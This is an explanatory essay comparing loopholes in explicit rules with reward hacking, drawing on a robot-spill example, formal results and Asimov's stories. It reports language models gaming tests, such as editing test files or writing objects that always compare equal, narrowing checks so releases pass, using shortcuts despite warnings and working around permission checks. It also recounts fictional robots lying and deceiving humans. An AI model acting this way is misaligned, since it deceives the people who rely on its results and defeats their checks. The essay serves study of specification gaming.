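# Exploiting Loopholes in Explicit Rules, Compared with Reward Hacking

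## Rules, scores and what counts as a loophole

An artificial agent is a program or robot that chooses its own actions, and its designers have to specify what it should achieve. They mostly do this by giving it either a score to make as high as possible or rules to keep. In both cases, the agent's behaviour can match what the designers wrote but not what they meant. Machine-learning researchers have documented this many times in agents that maximise a score. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an article from the AI company DeepMind, describes a collection of around 60 examples. It is harder to settle whether agents under explicit rules do the same thing as readily, partly because "as readily" can mean several things.

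### One spill, specified twice

Suppose a cleaning robot has to deal with spilled water in an office kitchen. The office manager wants a dry floor so that nobody slips. A designer could turn that wish into a score, "reduce visible liquid", which goes up as less water is visible, or into a rule, "no liquid may be visible on the floor". If the robot pulls a rubber mat over the puddle, it gets the best possible score and also obeys the rule, but the floor under the mat is as wet as before.

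Versions of both specifications appear in the research literature. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagined an office robot that earns reward for an environment free of messes. The robot might switch off its own vision or cover the messes with something opaque. A version of the rule appears in child psychology, where Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman (2021) begin *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning* with a mother who tells her child that she does not want to see anything on the floor when she comes back. She returns to find the toys in a heap on the bed.

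The sentence about visible liquid on the floor is an **explicit rule specification**, which is a set of stated conditions, in logic or in words, that behaviour either satisfies or violates. Mopping up half the puddle improves the score, but the rule is still violated because some water remains visible.

Visible liquid is also a **proxy**, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants. Designers use proxies because the real aim is often hard to state or measure, and a proxy usually tracks it well enough. A floor with no visible water is usually dry. The mat breaks that connection for both the score and the rule because both use the same proxy. The mat would have failed if the rule had required a floor that is dry to the touch, or if the score had come from a moisture sensor. A fair comparison of rules with scores has to use the same proxy for both, or it ends up comparing how carefully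 each was designed.

### Letter, spirit and loophole

The **letter** of a rule is what its wording literally requires, and its **spirit** is the purpose its author meant it to serve. The distinction is old in law, and ordinary people apply it easily. In *The letter versus the spirit of the law*, Garcia, Chen and Gordon (2014) asked 81 adults to imagine driving under a 55 mph speed limit set for safety reasons. Some were told they were driving at 57 mph and the rest at 87 mph. Most people in both groups said the driving was illegal. But nobody in the 57 mph group thought they deserved a ticket, compared with 88 percent of the 87 mph group. Only 40 percent of the 57 mph group thought they had gone against the law's intention, compared with everyone in the 87 mph group.

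The spirit of a rule is less definite than its letter. Garcia and colleagues define it as the *perceived* intention of a law, since people disagree about what laws are for and legislators themselves may forget. The spill example has the same difficulty. If the manager had visitors due in two minutes and cared only about how the kitchen looked, the mat would be a good solution. We can call it a failure only if we know that the point was to stop people slipping.

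A **loophole** is behaviour that follows a rule's wording but defeats its purpose. The table compares the mat with other things the robot might do under the rule, assuming the manager wants a dry, safe floor.

| What the robot does | Letter | Spirit | Name for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mops the floor dry | satisfied | served | compliance |
| Lays a mat over the puddle | satisfied | defeated | loophole |
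| Leaves the puddle in view | violated | defeated | open violation |
| Mops up the spill, leaves the dog's water bowl on the floor | violated | served | harmless breach |
| Leaves the puddle, tapes over the inspector's camera | violated | defeated | tampering |

A short rule can easily be both over-inclusive, meaning that it forbids harmless cases, and under-inclusive, meaning that it permits harmful ones. The water bowl is a harmless case that this rule forbids, and the mat is a harmful one that it permits.

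A behaviour is a loophole rather than an **open violation** if some reading of the words covers it. *Comparing the Evaluation and Production of Loophole Behavior* (Murthy, Parece et al., 2023) used this test to sort responses to instructions. A response counted as a loophole if it fitted a possible interpretation of the request but not the intended one, and as non-compliance if it fitted no possible interpretation. The paper's opening example is a child who must eat "some beans" before dessert and eats two. That loophole needs a strained reading of "some", whereas with the mat, "visible" keeps its ordinary meaning and the purpose still fails. Clearer wording would help with the beans, but the designer would have to pick a different condition for the spill.

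**Tampering** leaves the condition unmet and corrupts the check. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) makes a similar distinction for scores, between reward gaming, where an agent exploits a badly specified reward, and reward tampering, where it interferes with the process that computes the reward. The two can be hard to separate in practice. In one test environment from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), an agent meant to water tomatoes can alter its own observations and collect full reward while the plants stay dry, which the paper classifies as gaming. With rules, the classification depends largely on whether the wording mentions the checker. Putting tape over the lens is tampering if the rule is "no liquid may be visible on the floor", but a loophole if it is "the camera must record no liquid".

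An **honest misunderstanding** differs from these in what the agent believed, and an observer may see no difference. A new cleaner who sincerely thinks the manager cares only about appearances might lay the same mat. The gap between letter and spirit is the same, but the cleaner has not knowingly exploited it. To do that, an agent must understand what the author meant and act on another reading anyway. Murthy and colleagues stress that machines which game their objectives need not do this, and they object to calling such a machine a cheat. In their view, an algorithm that maximises a flawed score is achieving exactly the goal it has, and only the designer notices that the goal was wrong.

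### Reward hacking and the boat race

**Reward hacking** is raising a proxy score in a way that fails or harms the intended goal. The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). OpenAI researchers were training an agent to play the video game CoastRunners by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and gradually comes to favour those that bring more reward. Players understand that the goal is to finish a boat race quickly, preferably ahead of the others. The game, however, gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. The researchers assumed that the points would reflect success in the race and used them as the reward.

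The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to reach them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Its average score was still 20 percent higher than human players' and higher than it could have got by completing the course normally.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of such incidents, notes that the trick needed a lagoon and targets that come back, as well as the scoring. On a slightly different track, the same scoring would probably have produced an ordinary race. Whether a specification has a gap therefore depends on the agent's environment as well as on the wording or formula. The spill rule, "no liquid may be visible", might likewise work quite well in a kitchen with no mats, towels or trays.

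**Specification gaming** is the wider term, covering any behaviour that meets a stated objective or rule without achieving the intended result. Both the circling boat and the mat under the rule are examples. Usage varies. Dharna and colleagues treat "specification gaming" and "reward hacking" as synonyms. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) ties reward hacking more closely to exploiting the reward signal or the evaluation, such as the tests that grade a piece of code. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "reward hacking" for what models learn to exploit during training and "specification gaming" for what they do with a flawed task once they are in use.

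A solution can be surprising without being gaming. If the robot scattered sawdust on the water and swept it up, the manager might be startled but would have a dry floor. Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum from brilliant to degenerate, and concede that there is no objective way to tell the two apart. Telling them apart requires knowing what the designer wanted.

### Two intuitions about rules

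Many people's first thought is that rules are safer than scores, because once a rule is satisfied there is nothing to gain by doing more. The boat's score went up with every lap, so there was always a reason for another. Amodei and colleagues, writing about scores, describe a cleaning robot whose use of bleach might ordinarily track how much cleaning it does. If the robot earned reward for using bleach, it could pour the bleach down the drain. Under a rule that it must use at least one capful, it would gain nothing from using a second.

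Rules also have practical advantages. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic says that clear rules are more predictable, make violations easier to identify and make a model harder to manipulate, but that rules often fail to anticipate every situation. *Reward is not enough* (2022) argues that a score alone is insufficient. It gives the example of a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness, which must know beforehand what it must not do because nobody can sensibly leave it to discover the prohibitions by trial and error.

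The opposing intuition is that a rule is only a score with two values. Write *S*(*p*) = 1 if a plan *p* satisfies the rule and *S*(*p*) = 0 if it does not. An agent that satisfies the rule whenever it can is then an agent that maximises *S*. Mopping the floor and laying the mat both score 1, so *S* gives no reason to prefer mopping. If the mat takes ten seconds and mopping takes five minutes, an agent with even a slight preference for quick plans will lay the mat. Satisfying a rule works much like reaching a reward cap of 1. Amodei and colleagues note that capping an agent's reward can remove the incentive for some extreme strategies, but does not stop a robot from closing its eyes to avoid seeing dirt.

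Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm whose failure would look much the same under a rule as under a score. Its designers wanted it to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. The flipped block would also have satisfied a rule requiring the bottom face to be at least one block's height off the table.

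Both intuitions are partly right, but neither settles the comparison. The worry about extremes concerns how far an agent pushes, but the mat is an ordinary, easy plan well within what the rule allows. The two-valued argument is right about which plans are best, but it leaves out how an agent finds them. Dharna and colleagues give the example of NetHack, a dungeon game so hard that a reward for winning alone gives a learning agent no usable signal. Graded points can lead an agent towards an exploit gradually, whereas a score of 0 or 1 gives it no guidance until it stumbles on a plan that works. Two agents with the same best plans may therefore have quite different chances of finding the bad ones.

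### What "as readily" could mean

The comparison becomes manageable once "as readily" is split into three questions.

Gaps between letter and spirit exist in the specification and its surroundings before any agent acts. How common they are depends heavily on what one counts, and a rate from one setting may not carry over to another. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate language models, warns against combining the different mechanisms of reward hacking into one figure, and the same caution applies to measured rates of gaps in rules.

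A score maximiser always has a reason to search for loopholes, because one may lead to a higher score. Krakovna and colleagues add that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one would miss. A rule follower that has found one compliant plan has no reason to keep searching unless something else makes it prefer some compliant plans to others. That could be the effort of mopping, a further goal, or the order in which it considers its options. For people, it is usually a payoff. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) studies a language model that searches real regulations, as they stood before a later amendment, for ways to exploit them. It defines an exploit as a legal course of action that brings an outsized payoff while nominally complying with the rule as written.

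A simple maximiser carries out whichever plan scores highest, so whether to use a loophole it has found is hardly a separate question. An agent that can work out what the rule's author meant might leave the loophole alone or use it on purpose. *Loopholes*, a 2025 follow-up by Bridgers and others, recounts a deliberate case from the Russian revolution of 1917. Officers ordered Cossack cavalry to block marching mill-workers. The riders formed their line, then sat still while the workers ducked under the horses.

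Testing whether a language model exploits loopholes requires measuring both what it understands and what it does. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) measured both in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*. They told models to keep as many gold rings as possible but also to comply with the user, who then asked for "some" of them. In a separate test, they asked the models whether such a user wanted one ring or more than one. Several models answered correctly that the user wanted more than one, but gave only one when asked for "some".

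## How a score maximiser and a rule follower each come to exploit a gap

The CoastRunners boat collected points by circling in a lagoon when it should have been racing. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) defined this kind of mismatch exactly in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* and worked out when a proxy can avoid it. Their result also covers rules, since a rule is a score with two values. But it doesn't cover the choice between two plans that both satisfy the rule, and most loopholes involve that choice.

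### When a proxy is hackable

A **policy** is a complete account of how an agent acts in every situation, including any random choices it makes. Write *P*(*π*) for the proxy reward that policy *π* earns on average, and *T*(*π*) for the true reward, which measures what the designer actually wants. Skalse and colleagues call the proxy **hackable** if there are two policies *π* and *π′* such that

*P*(*π*) < *P*(*π′*) and *T*(*π*) > *T*(*π′*).

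In words, some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

Their example is a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot earns reward for the attic and the bedroom only, this proxy reward is unhackable, because no change that raises it lowers the true total. If the robot earns reward for the attic alone, cleaning the attic instead of the other two rooms raises the proxy from 0 to 1 but lowers the true reward from 2 to 1. A proxy can also be hackable because it ignores differences in value between rooms. A proxy that counts each room as 1 is unhackable if the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2. It becomes hackable if the kitchen is worth 3, because the attic and bedroom together score higher than the kitchen but are worth only 2.5.

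This robot either cleans each room or doesn't, so it has only eight policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that any finite set of policies, if at least two of them behave differently, has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor a copy of the true ranking.

The result is much worse for an agent that can choose its actions with any probabilities. Suppose the environment has finitely many states and actions, and rewards depend only on the current state and action. Suppose also that the available policies include an open set, roughly a region where the agent can move every action probability up or down a little. Then a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. The set of all policies includes an open set, and so does the set of policies that come close to the best proxy score, so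 it doesn't help to assume that the agent will be good at maximising the proxy.

Suppose two policies have the same proxy reward, but the first has a higher true reward. If a tiny adjustment to the second raises its proxy reward, it will score higher than the first on the proxy while its true reward is still lower, so the proxy is hackable. Such an adjustment is always possible within an open set of policies, unless the proxy is constant.

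*Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that this notion of an unhackable proxy is too restrictive to be useful. It starts instead from a reference policy, such as the way people already do the task, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) formalises this approach by defining a proxy as hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true reward than the reference policy. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their own definition may be too strict. Under it, a dishwashing reward is hackable if some policy would solve climate change but leave the dishes dirty, although no robot is likely to come across that policy while learning to wash dishes. They also stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking.

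### A rule as a score of 0 or 1

The office manager's rule is that no liquid may be visible on the floor, so a plan's score *S* is 1 if it follows the rule and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a mopped floor is worth 10 to the manager, a puddle under a rubber mat is worth 5 because the mat gives some grip, and a puddle in plain view is worth 4. The first two plans score 1 and the last scores 0. The rule is unhackable among these three plans, because switching from a plan that scores 0 to one that scores 1 always makes the manager better off.

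If the robot can also toss a coin to choose between mopping and leaving the puddle in view, the coin toss scores 0.5 and is worth 7 on average. Switching from the coin toss to the mat raises the score to 1 but lowers the value to 5, so the rule is hackable after all, as the theorem predicts. Skalse and colleagues use a similar gamble to show that a step-shaped proxy can be hackable even when it looks like a harmless simplification of a smooth true reward.

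The manager is worried less about coin tosses than about the switch from mopping to the mat, which loses 5 and leaves *S* at 1. The definition of hackability doesn't count that switch because the proxy doesn't rise. The tie also affects the reference-policy definition. Mopping and the mat both maximise *S*, so whether the maximising policy is better or worse than an ordinary cleaner depends on which one the robot happens to pick.

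An agent that cares only about *S* therefore has no reason to prefer the loophole, and no reason to avoid it.

### What breaks the tie

Suppose 40 of the robot's possible plans for the spill satisfy the rule. Of those, 36 clean the floor, 3 hide the water under a mat and 1 hides it under paper. If the robot picks a compliant plan at random, with each equally likely, it has a 4 in 40 chance, or 10%, of exploiting the gap. If it always picks the quickest compliant plan, it exploits the gap every time, because covering a puddle takes seconds and cleaning it up takes minutes.

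The manager discovers a wet mat and bans mats. This leaves 37 compliant plans, only one of which hides the water. The random robot now exploits the gap 1 time in 37, or 2.7%, but the cost-cutting robot uses paper instead and still exploits it every time. Banning paper as well would bring both rates to zero, but only because the example lists every possible plan. In a real kitchen, a robot could also hide the water with towels, trays or the doormat from the corridor.

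The rate reaches 100% because the hiding plans skip the cleaning, which takes most of the effort. If effort had nothing to do with whether a plan hid the water, the easiest of the 40 plans would be a hiding plan 10% of the time, just as under random choice. With many rules, doing what the rule is meant to achieve takes more effort than getting around it, since people seldom need a rule to make someone do what is already easiest. But a robot with a built-in mop might dry the floor by driving over it, which would be easier than fetching a mat. That robot would never use the loophole, even though its rule had the same gap.

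The order of search can also determine which compliant plan a robot chooses. A robot that stops at the first one it finds will probably mop if it starts with what human cleaners do, and will probably use the mat if it starts with the shortest sequences of movements.

### Pursuing a goal within rules

Most useful agents have something to achieve as well as rules to obey. Let *C* be the set of plans that satisfy the rules and *U*(*p*) the value of plan *p* for the agent's goal. The agent looks for the plan in *C* with the highest *U*, which mathematicians call constrained optimisation. Now divide *C* into the plans that serve the rules' purpose and the loopholes. The agent uses a loophole whenever

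best *U* among the loopholes > best *U* among the plans that serve the purpose.

The number of honest plans and loopholes does not affect which plan a score maximiser chooses. If one way to hide the water is faster than a thousand ways to clean the floor, the agent hides the water. Patching a loophole improves the agent's behaviour only if no remaining loophole scores higher than the best honest plan. Otherwise, the agent switches to the next-best loophole.

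A stricter rule can make the problem worse. If the manager changes "no visible liquid" to "no visible trace of moisture", mopping takes longer but laying the mat does not, so the robot saves more time than before by hiding the water.

A controller that minimises fuel use while satisfying a logical specification has a goal and rules that limit how it may pursue that goal. So does a language model trained for reward inside simulated regulations, as in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. In both cases, the goal gives the agent an incentive to find a way round the rules.

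Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers who use rewards must prevent hacking by limiting the set of possible policies or by controlling the optimisation. Hard rules are one way to limit the policies. They work if they exclude the policies for which the proxy and the true reward differ greatly, but to write such rules a designer needs to know roughly which policies those are.

### Where graded scores still differ

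A graded score gives a maximiser a reason to keep raising the score after the task is done. Skalse and colleagues describe a pattern seen in several experiments, in which the proxy and the true reward rise together at first, then the true reward suddenly collapses while the proxy keeps rising. A score of 0 or 1 cannot produce that last stage, because it cannot rise above 1. In 2022 experiments that Skalse and colleagues summarise, Pan and colleagues built imperfect proxies by hand for a range of environments, and optimising them led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

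Graded scores also reward extremes. In one case that Skalse and colleagues mention, a learning algorithm discovered that a simulated running creature could cartwheel, and it beat earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator. *Embedded Agency* (2019) connects this with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once they optimise for it, and argues that some versions of the problem tend to appear only under stronger optimisation. A proxy may work well for all ordinary plans and fail only for extreme ones. A rule with a modest threshold gives an agent no reason to choose an extreme plan, though the agent's other goal might.

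An all-or-nothing condition gives no credit for an honest attempt that almost meets it. *Why do models task game*, an August 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, tested how much this matters. The language model DeepSeek v4 Pro had to write a function that recognises prime numbers, but one of the six tests wrongly required the function to report that 7 is not prime. The model could read the script that computed its reward. In one version, the reward was the fraction of tests passed, so an honest program earned 5/6. In the other, the reward was 1 for passing all six tests and 0 otherwise, so an honest program earned nothing.

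The model wrote special code to pass the faulty test more often under the all-or-nothing reward than under partial credit, with or without a written rule against special-casing the tests. Cheating gained more under the all-or-nothing reward (a full point rather than 1/6), but changing the size of the partial credit made no difference, so the model seems to have distinguished between total and partial failure without weighing the points. This is one model on one small task, but it is some evidence against assuming that a pass-or-fail condition is always safer, at least where no honest solution passes.

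### Sampling from good plans

An agent could also break ties, or choose among plans in general, without always taking the top-ranked one. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed **quantilizers**, which do this. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer starts with a base distribution over actions, which might reflect how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected value, keeps the top slice and draws from it at random. *Embedded Agency* compares this to picking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten one. A random pick is very likely to be fine, but an agent that searched hard for the "best" apple by a faulty measure might end up choosing from only bad ones.

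A quantilizer that keeps the top fraction *q* of the base distribution chooses any action at most 1/*q* times as often as the base distribution does. If it keeps the top tenth, its expected harm is therefore at most ten times that of drawing from the base distribution.

The spill example shows how this bound works. If the base distribution makes all 100 plans equally likely, and compliant plans rank above the others and cheap ones above expensive ones, the top ten are the four that hide the water and the six cheapest ways to clean it up. The robot therefore hides the water 40% of the time, exactly ten times the 4% under the base distribution. After the ban on mats, the top ten contain the paper plan and nine cleaning plans.

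| How the robot chooses | Hides the water, original rule | Hides the water, mats banned |
|---|---|---|
| Any compliant plan at random | 10% | 2.7% |
| A random plan from the top tenth | 40% | 10% |
| The cheapest compliant plan | 100% | 100% |

The base distribution matters more than it appears from these figures. If it came from watching careful cleaners who hide one spill in a thousand, the same quantilizer would hide the water at most 1% of the time.

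If the robot ranks plans by the rule alone, all 40 compliant plans tie again. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives a version of the definition that divides the probability among tied options in proportion to the base distribution, which brings the rate back to 10%. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, follows Taylor in allowing any order among ties, so the top ten might include all four hiding plans or none.

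MIRI presents quantilization as a formal version of satisficing, which means looking for a result that is good enough. A plain rule follower is also a satisficer. A known weakness of satisficers is that they may build a maximiser or hand over to one, because that is an effective way to reach almost any threshold. A quantilizer avoids this if its base distribution makes either action very unlikely. It still does badly in repeated games and in situations where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value.

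Carey adds that the guarantee is useful only if there is a limit to how much better a plan can be than its proxy score suggests. Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed proxies. In one, the designer wanted a one-legged robot to hop forwards but rewarded it for leaning forwards, and an ordinary reinforcement learner leaned over and fell. The ordinary learners gamed the proxy in all three tasks, and the quantilizers outperformed them. However, the quantilizers did clearly better than simple imitation of the human demonstrations only on the hopping task, and only with a slice of 1%. On the other two tasks, they did somewhat worse than imitation. Much of the protection may therefore have come from staying close to what people do.

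Google DeepMind is sceptical for a different reason. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), it expects that making an agent optimise less strongly would restrict all its planning and significantly reduce its performance, so the safety benefit would not justify the loss.

### Measured rates in language models

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, published in May 2026, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its developers or users do not want. In one, a customer-service model is supposed to give every customer a link for rating the conversation, but can leave it out for angry ones. In another, a sales model can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. Every leading model they tested exploited its specification at least sometimes in most of the settings.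 Grok 4 did so most, and the two Claude models, Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, did so least.

To see what training contributes, they compared four pairs of models, each consisting of a model before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The exploitation rate rose in all four pairs, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The smallest increase was in a pair whose earlier model had already learned from other models' written reasoning; the next smallest was 56%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the rest. All these models had trained on coding problems, so they may have learned the exploits, or habits leading to them, from that training. Greater ability may also explain part of the rise, because the earlier models sometimes made too little progress on the complicated tasks to reach the exploit. *SpecBench* (2026) cites a similar result from *Reward Hacking Benchmark*,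 where reinforcement learning after initial training raised the exploit rate from 0.6% to 13.9%.

More reasoning before answering had a weaker effect. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested six models at both low and high reasoning effort. All six exploited more at high effort, but the error bars overlapped for three. Each model also had at least one setting where extra reasoning reduced exploitation. The two Claude models exploited at or near their highest rates with no reasoning.

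Many of these tests are closer to rules than to graded scores. The sales model either reaches its quota or doesn't, and a unit test, a small automatic check on a program, is a stated condition that the program either meets or doesn't. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses this property by altering the tests in two existing sets of coding problems so that they contradict the written task. It tells models to put the written task first, so any program that follows the instructions fails the tests. This is like removing all 36 cleaning plans from the spill example and counting how often the agent hides the water instead of reporting a problem.

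GPT-5 passed 76% of the problems drawn from real software projects when one expected answer was wrong, and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On shorter, single-file problems with one wrong answer, it passed only 2.9%. The instructions forbade the models to modify the tests. Claude models mostly broke that rule openly by editing the test files. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, some of which left the tests untouched, such as writing an object that compares as equal to anything, so that every comparison in the test succeeds. This complies with the ban on editing tests but defeats their purpose.

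The wording of the instructions had a large effect on the shorter problems. With contradictory tests and a loose prompt, GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time. When the prompt told them to stop and explain any flawed test, GPT-5's rate fell to 1% and o3's to 33%. On the problems from real projects, strict wording lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%, but giving it a phrase that would end the task and call for human help reduced the rate to 9%. The same option reduced Claude Opus 4.1's cheating much less.

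Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also told their models not to use the specific exploit in each setting. This lowered the exploitation rate for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. Exploitation fell almost to zero in the sales setting but only slightly in the coding ones. They point out that developers usually cannot name every exploit in advance, so the effect in real use would probably be smaller.

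Results from newer models support this. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) asked seven agents to build predictive models from tables of data and raise their score on a public test. Two of the three tasks contained both a real pattern to learn and an optional shortcut. In one of them, an agent could look up past values for the same device instead of predicting new ones, which works on the public test but fails on fresh data. The agents' final solutions relied on illegitimate gains in 57.1% of runs. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, at 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 the lowest, at 20.8%.

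Half of those runs asked only for a high score, and agents used the shortcut in 60.2% of them, arguably doing as they were told. In the other half, the prompt warned explicitly against such shortcuts, and the rate was still 54.0%. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the drop, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate was higher with the warning. Six of the seven agents showed, in most of the runs where they used the shortcut, that they had recognised the problem.

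Whether someone will check the work can matter more than a general warning. In another experiment from *Why do models task game*, DeepSeek v4 Pro had to write a check that would run on all of a project's Python files and block any release with type errors. It then had to get a release through that check, although the project already contained 258 type errors. In 69 of 100 runs, the model left the errors unfixed and typically wrote a check that looked only at the files being changed. When the prompt mentioned that a simple pattern-matching script would inspect the check, the most common workaround covered all the Python files but ran only if one of them had changed, so the release could go through without triggering it. Mentioning review by a senior engineer reduced such workarounds more than mentioning the script did.

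Developers report some progress. *Reward Hacking*, a web page summarising Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model's exploitation rate on impossible coding problems was 37.5%, and 20.0% with a prompt against hacking. The same prompt lowered Claude Opus 4.6's rate from 45.0% to 37.5%. On impossible tasks in a graphical interface, however, the same kind of prompt raised Opus 4.6's rate from 24.0% to 31.6%. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) says that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs from Anthropic's internal use, the model worked around broken permission checks or safety filters to complete the user's task.

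No single exploit rate can serve as the baseline for score maximisers. On *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, rates ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9%. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which plants exploits in 21 text-based games, found that a model's tendency to hack in one setting does not predict its behaviour in another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was one of the two best models in those games, with a low hack rate and many honest wins, but it exploited the shortcuts in 69.4% of runs on the data tasks of Prasad and colleagues.

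## Asimov's Three Laws read as a specification

The best-known explicit rules for machines are Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which he first set out in the science fiction story *Runaround* (1942). His robots fail in many ways but rarely by finding loopholes in their orders, although people often remember the stories that way.

### The laws as a ranking

The First Law forbids a robot from injuring a human being or, through inaction, letting one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence unless that conflicts with either of the others.

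Read strictly, the laws rank every plan open to the robot. A three-digit number can represent each plan's rank. The first digit is 1 if the plan injures a human or lets one come to harm, the second is 1 if it disobeys an order, and the third is 1 if it endangers the robot. Otherwise each digit is 0. The robot takes the plan with the lowest number. If it can carry out an order only by walking into a fire, obeying scores 001 and refusing scores 010, so it walks in. If walking in would also bring a ceiling down on somebody, obeying scores 101, so the robot refuses. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic ordering, after the order of words in a dictionary, and it means that no amount of danger to the robot can justify disobeying an order.

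Plans with the same digits are tied, as mopping the floor and laying the mat over it were under the office manager's rule. The First Law could break that tie, because someone might still slip on the wet floor under the mat. But it rules out laying the mat only if the robot foresees the fall and counts it as harm.

The laws do not define "human being", "harm" or "inaction". In *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (1993), the consultant Roger Clarke treats the stories as a thought experiment in engineering and works through what a robot would have to decide to apply the laws. It must tell humans from robots and orders from casual requests. It must also decide whether hurt feelings count as harm, and how to compare a likely small injury to one person with an unlikely serious injury to another. Courts struggle with vague words too, but a robot would have to resolve them before acting.

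Clarke also points out that a robot often cannot act without some risk to a human. The strict ranking works badly in these cases. If any risk counts as harm and standing still is safe, the robot refuses all work. If standing still also carries some risk, every plan has a 1 as its first digit, so the First Law no longer distinguishes between them and the robot simply obeys orders. Asimov's robots therefore weigh one harm against another. In "Robbie", a robot snatches a girl out of the path of a tractor and knocks the breath out of her, because it judges that better than letting the tractor hit her.

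### What goes wrong in the stories

In "Runaround", two engineers on Mercury, Gregory Powell and Mike Donovan, need selenium to survive and send a robot called Speedy to fetch it. Donovan gives the order casually. Speedy was expensive to build, so its makers gave it an unusually strong Third Law. There is danger near the selenium pool, and Speedy ends up circling the pool.

Under a strict ranking, Speedy would have gone straight in, because the Second Law (obey orders) outranks the Third (protect yourself). Asimov creates the deadlock by giving the laws strengths that can balance. Suppose the order pulls with a constant strength of 4, and the danger pushes back with a strength of 2,000 divided by the distance in metres. The two cancel at 500 metres, so the robot circles at that distance. The printed laws are a ranking, but Speedy's version works more like a score that weights obedience and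 self-preservation. Powell breaks the deadlock by putting himself in danger, which brings in the much stronger First Law. Speedy is caught in a conflict between laws and has not found a loophole, since running in circles does not fetch the selenium.

"Little Lost Robot" (1947) comes closer. Scientists at a research base have to work briefly near gamma radiation. The exposure is fairly harmless, but robots keep rushing in to rescue them. The base therefore obtains some robots whose First Law lacks the inaction clause. This change is a patch for the full law, which was over-inclusive.

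Susan Calvin, a robot psychologist, explains how the shortened law could allow a killing. A robot could let go of a heavy weight above a man, knowing that it was quick and strong enough to catch the weight in time, so letting go would not injure him. Once the weight was falling, the shortened law would not oblige the robot to catch it.

This works only if the law applies to each act separately. If the robot meant from the start to let the weight land, letting go would be the first step in a killing, and a law that covered whole plans would forbid it. The robot also needs a motive, because the laws give it no reason to prefer killing the man to leaving him alone. Asimov's character Calvin says that robots are superior to humans and resent being dominated by them, and that only the First Law keeps them obedient. Resentment would lead the robot to choose the killing from among the plans the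 laws allow, just as saving effort decides the choice for the robot with the mat. No robot in the story drops a weight on anyone in this way.

An irritated scientist tells the modified robot, Nestor 10, to go and lose itself, meaning that it should leave him alone. Nestor 10 obeys his words in a way he never intended, by hiding among 62 robots that look just like it and lying to avoid discovery. When Calvin tests the group by putting a man in apparent danger beyond electrified cables, Nestor 10 has already persuaded the others to stay in their seats, since they would burn out before they could reach him. Calvin suspects that, besides following the order, Nestor 10 wants to prove itself cleverer than the humans.

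In *The Naked Sun* (1957), the detective Elijah Baley works out how a human could use robots to poison someone. The poisoner tells one robot to add a liquid to some milk, assuring it that the liquid is harmless and that nobody will drink the mixture. A second robot, which knows nothing about the liquid, is then ordered to serve the milk. Neither robot knowingly harms anyone. Baley concludes that the First Law covers only the harm a robot knows about, so anyone who controls what robots know can use them as weapons. Clarke adds that an attacker might use a simpler trick and disable a robot guard by ordering it to wait.

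The loophole in *Robots and Empire* (1985) is the definition of "human". The people of the planet Solaria have built robots that count only speakers with a Solarian accent as human. These robots attack visitors and, by their own definition, still obey the First Law.

Two other robots in the novel go in the opposite direction. They notice that roboticists can alter the laws by altering definitions, and wonder whether robots might do the same. One of them concludes that a higher law, the Zeroth Law, forbids robots to harm humanity as a whole. Asimov had tried out the idea in "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), where Machines that manage the world's economy make small errors on purpose. Calvin explains that the errors remove the Machines' opponents from their positions, which hurts a few people slightly but keeps the Machines working for everyone else. Clarke instead reads the errors as a way to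 make people believe that the Machines are fallible and still need humans.
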